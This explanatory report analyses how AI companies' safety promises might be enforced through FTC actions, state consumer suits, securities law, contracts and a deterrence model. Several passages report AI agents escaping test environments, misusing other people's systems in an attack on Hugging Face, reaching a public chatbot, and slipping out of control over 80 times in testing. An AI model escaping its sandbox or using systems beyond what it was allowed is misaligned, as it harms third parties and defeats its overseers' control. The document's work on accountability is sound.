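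The FTC's case against Facebook shows what can happen after a company breaks a public promise. Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, but in December 2009 it changed the site so that some information they had hidden, such as their friend lists, became public. The FTC brought charges in 2011. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but it accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order, partly by misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could collect, and Facebook paid a $5 billion fine.

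The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of an existing order. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also took away its usual way of getting customers' money back. An AI company that broke a safety promise for the first time would therefore probably face legal fees, some embarrassment and an order, but the order would make the promise legally binding.

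The outside assessor helped less than the FTC might have hoped. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The resulting scandal led to the second case.

A vague promise usually creates no legal liability because nobody can show that it was false. OpenAI has written that safety is "core to our mission", a phrase that appears in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company. The phrase contains no specific factual claim that a customer could disprove. Lawyers call such language puffery, a boast that reasonable people do not rely on.

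Customers can detect a misleading price more easily. In October 2026 the FTC and 20 states sued the discount chain Dollar General for charging more at the till than on the shelf. The chain had received at least 29,265 complaints about this in just over three years, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). A shopper can check the shelf price against the receipt, but someone using ChatGPT cannot tell whether OpenAI was monitoring its models while it trained them.

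Privacy promises are a closer parallel, because customers cannot see what happens to their data either. In a pending case, the FTC alleges that the telehealth company Hims & Hers shared customers' health information with Meta and Snap despite assuring customers of their privacy. Seven states have joined that suit, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

Another problem with AI safety promises is that the people at risk may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose OpenAI's product because of a safety promise. Here the FTC can use the other half of the ban, on unfair practices, which does not require a promise. It must show that the company caused consumers substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, according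 to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. The inquiry became public on 30 September, one day after the companies signed the White House Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC could use the subpoenaed material to compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

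On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not confirm whether OpenAI's leaders were among them. By early November it had announced no action against either company and given no dates for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026). The FTC may decide after investigating that nobody broke the law.

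The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters that logs from the incidents showed AI systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own, and that companies should answer for the harm. On that view, a developer could not excuse itself by blaming the AI. Ferguson also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he both helps oversee the accord and runs the agency that could act if a signatory lied to customers about keeping it.

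According to Infobae, an FTC official told Reuters that the inquiry also includes METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic. Evidence from an evaluator could help show whether a company's public claims were true. But a company that expects a regulator to see its evaluator's files may be less open with the evaluator.

### State consumer laws

Every American state has a law against deceptive practices, and many are stronger than the federal law because the state can seek penalties for a first offence. In California, the Attorney General has to show that a company's statements were likely to deceive the public. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. They can ask a court to stop the practice and return their money, but they cannot collect civil penalties.

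California's suit over the Hugging Face attack is the closest test so far of a broken safety promise. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He calls these statements misleading because, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

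These assurances are harder to dismiss as puffery than "core to our mission", because whether a testing environment was secure is a question of fact. OpenAI could still argue that it described its safeguards truthfully and that they later failed. The case may depend on what OpenAI said and what it knew at the time. The state has some evidence of what it knew, because OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautioned that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

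If a court counted only those incidents, the penalty would be trivial. At $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would come to $200,000 for each of the two named defendants, or $400,000 in total. But a court can instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

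Eight other states have made a similar argument about ChatGPT. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), their attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on 14 October, alleging that it marketed the chatbot as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values.

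### Florida's request to a judge

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, but one passage of its complaint is about an abandoned promise. OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a company whose investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and in October 2025 it removed that cap.

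Florida has a fair point about OpenAI's character, but the passage would make a weak deception claim by itself. OpenAI changed its structure publicly, more than three years before it launched ChatGPT, so it is hard to argue that users signed up believing OpenAI was still a pure charity. Florida's complaint about advertising is stronger, because leaving out an important fact can be as deceptive as stating a false one. It alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT for tasks such as managing users' healthcare without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

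On 28 September Florida asked the judge for a temporary order that would go much further, stopping OpenAI from developing AI models unless an independent third party had supplied safeguards and given its approval. Florida used the company's own words as evidence, writing that OpenAI's leaders had asked governments "to tie them to the mast" and that the state's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, was "answering your cry for help", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

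Three days earlier OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models after an agent got out of its test environment and reached a public chatbot. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". That promise would be very difficult to enforce in court, because nobody outside the company could prove that it lacked confidence. Florida's order would instead require an outsider's approval, a condition that no signatory of the White House Accord has offered to accept.

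Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. It faces two obstacles. Judges usually fit an order to the wrong it is meant to stop, and much of Florida's case concerns how ChatGPT treats its users rather than how OpenAI trains new models. The law Florida cites allows orders that are "effective throughout the state", but such an order is unlikely to have force beyond Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. This matters because OpenAI does most of its work in California.

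### A suit built on warnings

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models. They are suing under the same California law as the Attorney General but rely on its ban on unlawful and unfair conduct, so they do not need to prove that anyone broke a promise.

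Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat its dangerous products as inevitable or regulate itself while making them. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they also cite a California law that prevents developers from defending themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

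The nonprofits, whose suit is only weeks old, must first show that they have standing to sue. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent responding to an unfair practice as a loss. Their request to freeze the most advanced work of five companies is a bigger difficulty. California judges can decline to rule when a case would make them set complicated economic policy, and this request comes close to that.

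A company's lawyers could conclude from this suit that its executives should talk less about danger. But once the company sells shares to the public, the law gives executives reason to talk about it more.

### Misleading investors

Anthropic applied on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the same day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives, and listed in November. In its filings it warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models, and that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

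Under the main US anti-fraud rule, investors who sue must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. They must also prove that they relied on the statement, which courts often presume when shares trade on a public market, and that they lost money because of it. The SEC can also sue, without showing that any investor lost money. People who buy shares in a public offering have an easier claim over false statements in the offering documents, because they don't have to prove that the company knew the statements were false. The anti-fraud rule also covers private sales of shares, so OpenAI is not exempt, but a public listing creates many more potential plaintiffs and a daily share price for measuring their losses.

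Vague promises can also escape liability in shareholder lawsuits. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had publicly promoted that code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, reasoning that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and does not imply that everyone follows it. An AI company could argue much the same about a safety framework full of words like "strive" and "intend". It would have more trouble defending a false statement that an outside evaluator had tested a named model before release.

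Warnings protect a company only if they are honest. In 2021 the same court allowed a suit by investors against Google's parent, Alphabet. They alleged that the company had warned them security failures might happen when it already knew of a serious one. An AI company would take a similar risk if it warned that its agents "could" break into other people's systems while hiding cases in which they had.

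Shareholder lawsuits are poorly suited to enforcing a safety promise, however. Suppose a listed company secretly skips a promised month of testing and releases its model early, and its sales and share price rise. Shareholders have no loss to sue over unless the truth comes out and the price falls. Even then, they can recover only what they lost on their shares, and anyone the model harmed has to bring a separate case.

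### Contracts

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise enforceable, and it works even if the company never deceived anybody. The other party has to prove that the promise was part of the agreement, that the company broke it, and usually that the breach caused a loss.

The White House pledges and the accord are almost certainly not contracts, because a contract normally requires each side to give something in return, and the government promised the companies nothing. Their wording would also make them hard to enforce. In 2023 the companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last, and a judge cannot easily decide whether a company has broken an intention.

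A bank or hospital that buys access to a model can protect itself better by writing the safety duty into its contract. It could, for example, require an outside test before each major update and a refund if the developer skips one. Without such a clause, it may recover little, because business software contracts commonly say that the written terms are the whole agreement, which excludes promises made in blog posts, and often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. People outside the contract generally can't enforce it, even if a breach harms them badly.

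The US government has an extra remedy when it is the customer. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose a federal agency pays $10 million for a model on condition that an independent auditor has checked it, and the developer falsely certifies that one has. If the court decides that the government lost the whole price, the developer owes $30 million before penalties. An employee who knows the truth can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives insiders a strong reason to come forward.

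In October 2025, OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with California's Attorney General, who was reviewing its change of corporate structure. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has since asked him to examine whether OpenAI's foundation is keeping its commitments under the memorandum, but the coalition cannot enforce them itself because it was not a party.

### When breaking a promise pays

A company that thinks only about money will break a promise when its gain is larger than the cost it expects, or G > p × (F + L). Here G is the gain, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine, and L is the other losses if the company is caught, such as departing customers, lawsuits and staff who resign.

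Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains $50 million by skipping a promised round of tests and has a 50% chance of getting caught. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. For the expected cost to exceed the gain, the fine and any other losses from getting caught must total more than $100 million. The fine therefore deters the company only if the other losses exceed $99 million.

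Now suppose the company has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year and the fine is 3% of that, the maximum under the EU's AI Act for a company this large. The fine is $1.5 billion and the expected fine is $750 million, or 15 times the gain. The company then has a reason to keep its promise even if it would lose nothing else by breaking it.

The next table changes the chance of detection and the fine separately, keeping the gain at $50 million.

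| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected fine | Other losses needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | More than $499 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $0.5 million | More than $99 million |
| 90% | $1 million | $0.9 million | More than about $55 million |
| 2% | $1.5 billion | $30 million | More than $1 billion |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $150 million | None |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $750 million | None |

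Better verification helps a lot when the fine is small, but it is not enough by itself to deter a company from breaking its promise. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, perhaps by embedding evaluators in the company, nearly halves the other losses needed to deter it. Yet even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would be far below a $50 million gain. Evaluators would deter this company mainly by telling customers, investors and courts what it had done.

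A higher penalty works only if the company thinks it might be caught. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine above $100 million is enough by itself. Reaching that amount would take more than 100 violations at SB 53's maximum, or more than 40,000 at $2,500 each under California's unfair competition law. The Johnson & Johnson case involved well over 40,000 violations. Even a $1.5 billion fine is enough only if the chance of detection is above about 3.3%.

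These calculations overstate the expected European fine, because 3% is a maximum and detection does not always lead to punishment. If regulators punish one detected breach in four, and the typical fine is a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine falls from $750 million to less than $19 million. The company would then break its promise unless it expected substantial other losses.

The hypothetical $50 million gain may also be too small. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $50 million about every nine hours. If skipping the tests let it beat a rival to market and brought in an extra $1 billion, the full European fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 67%.

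For this reason, court orders can matter more than fines. If a judge makes a company hold back a model for 30 days, and each day costs it $5 million in lost profit, the delay costs $150 million, well over the missing $99 million. Florida and California are both asking for orders that would restrict how OpenAI develops its models, and either order could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum fine.
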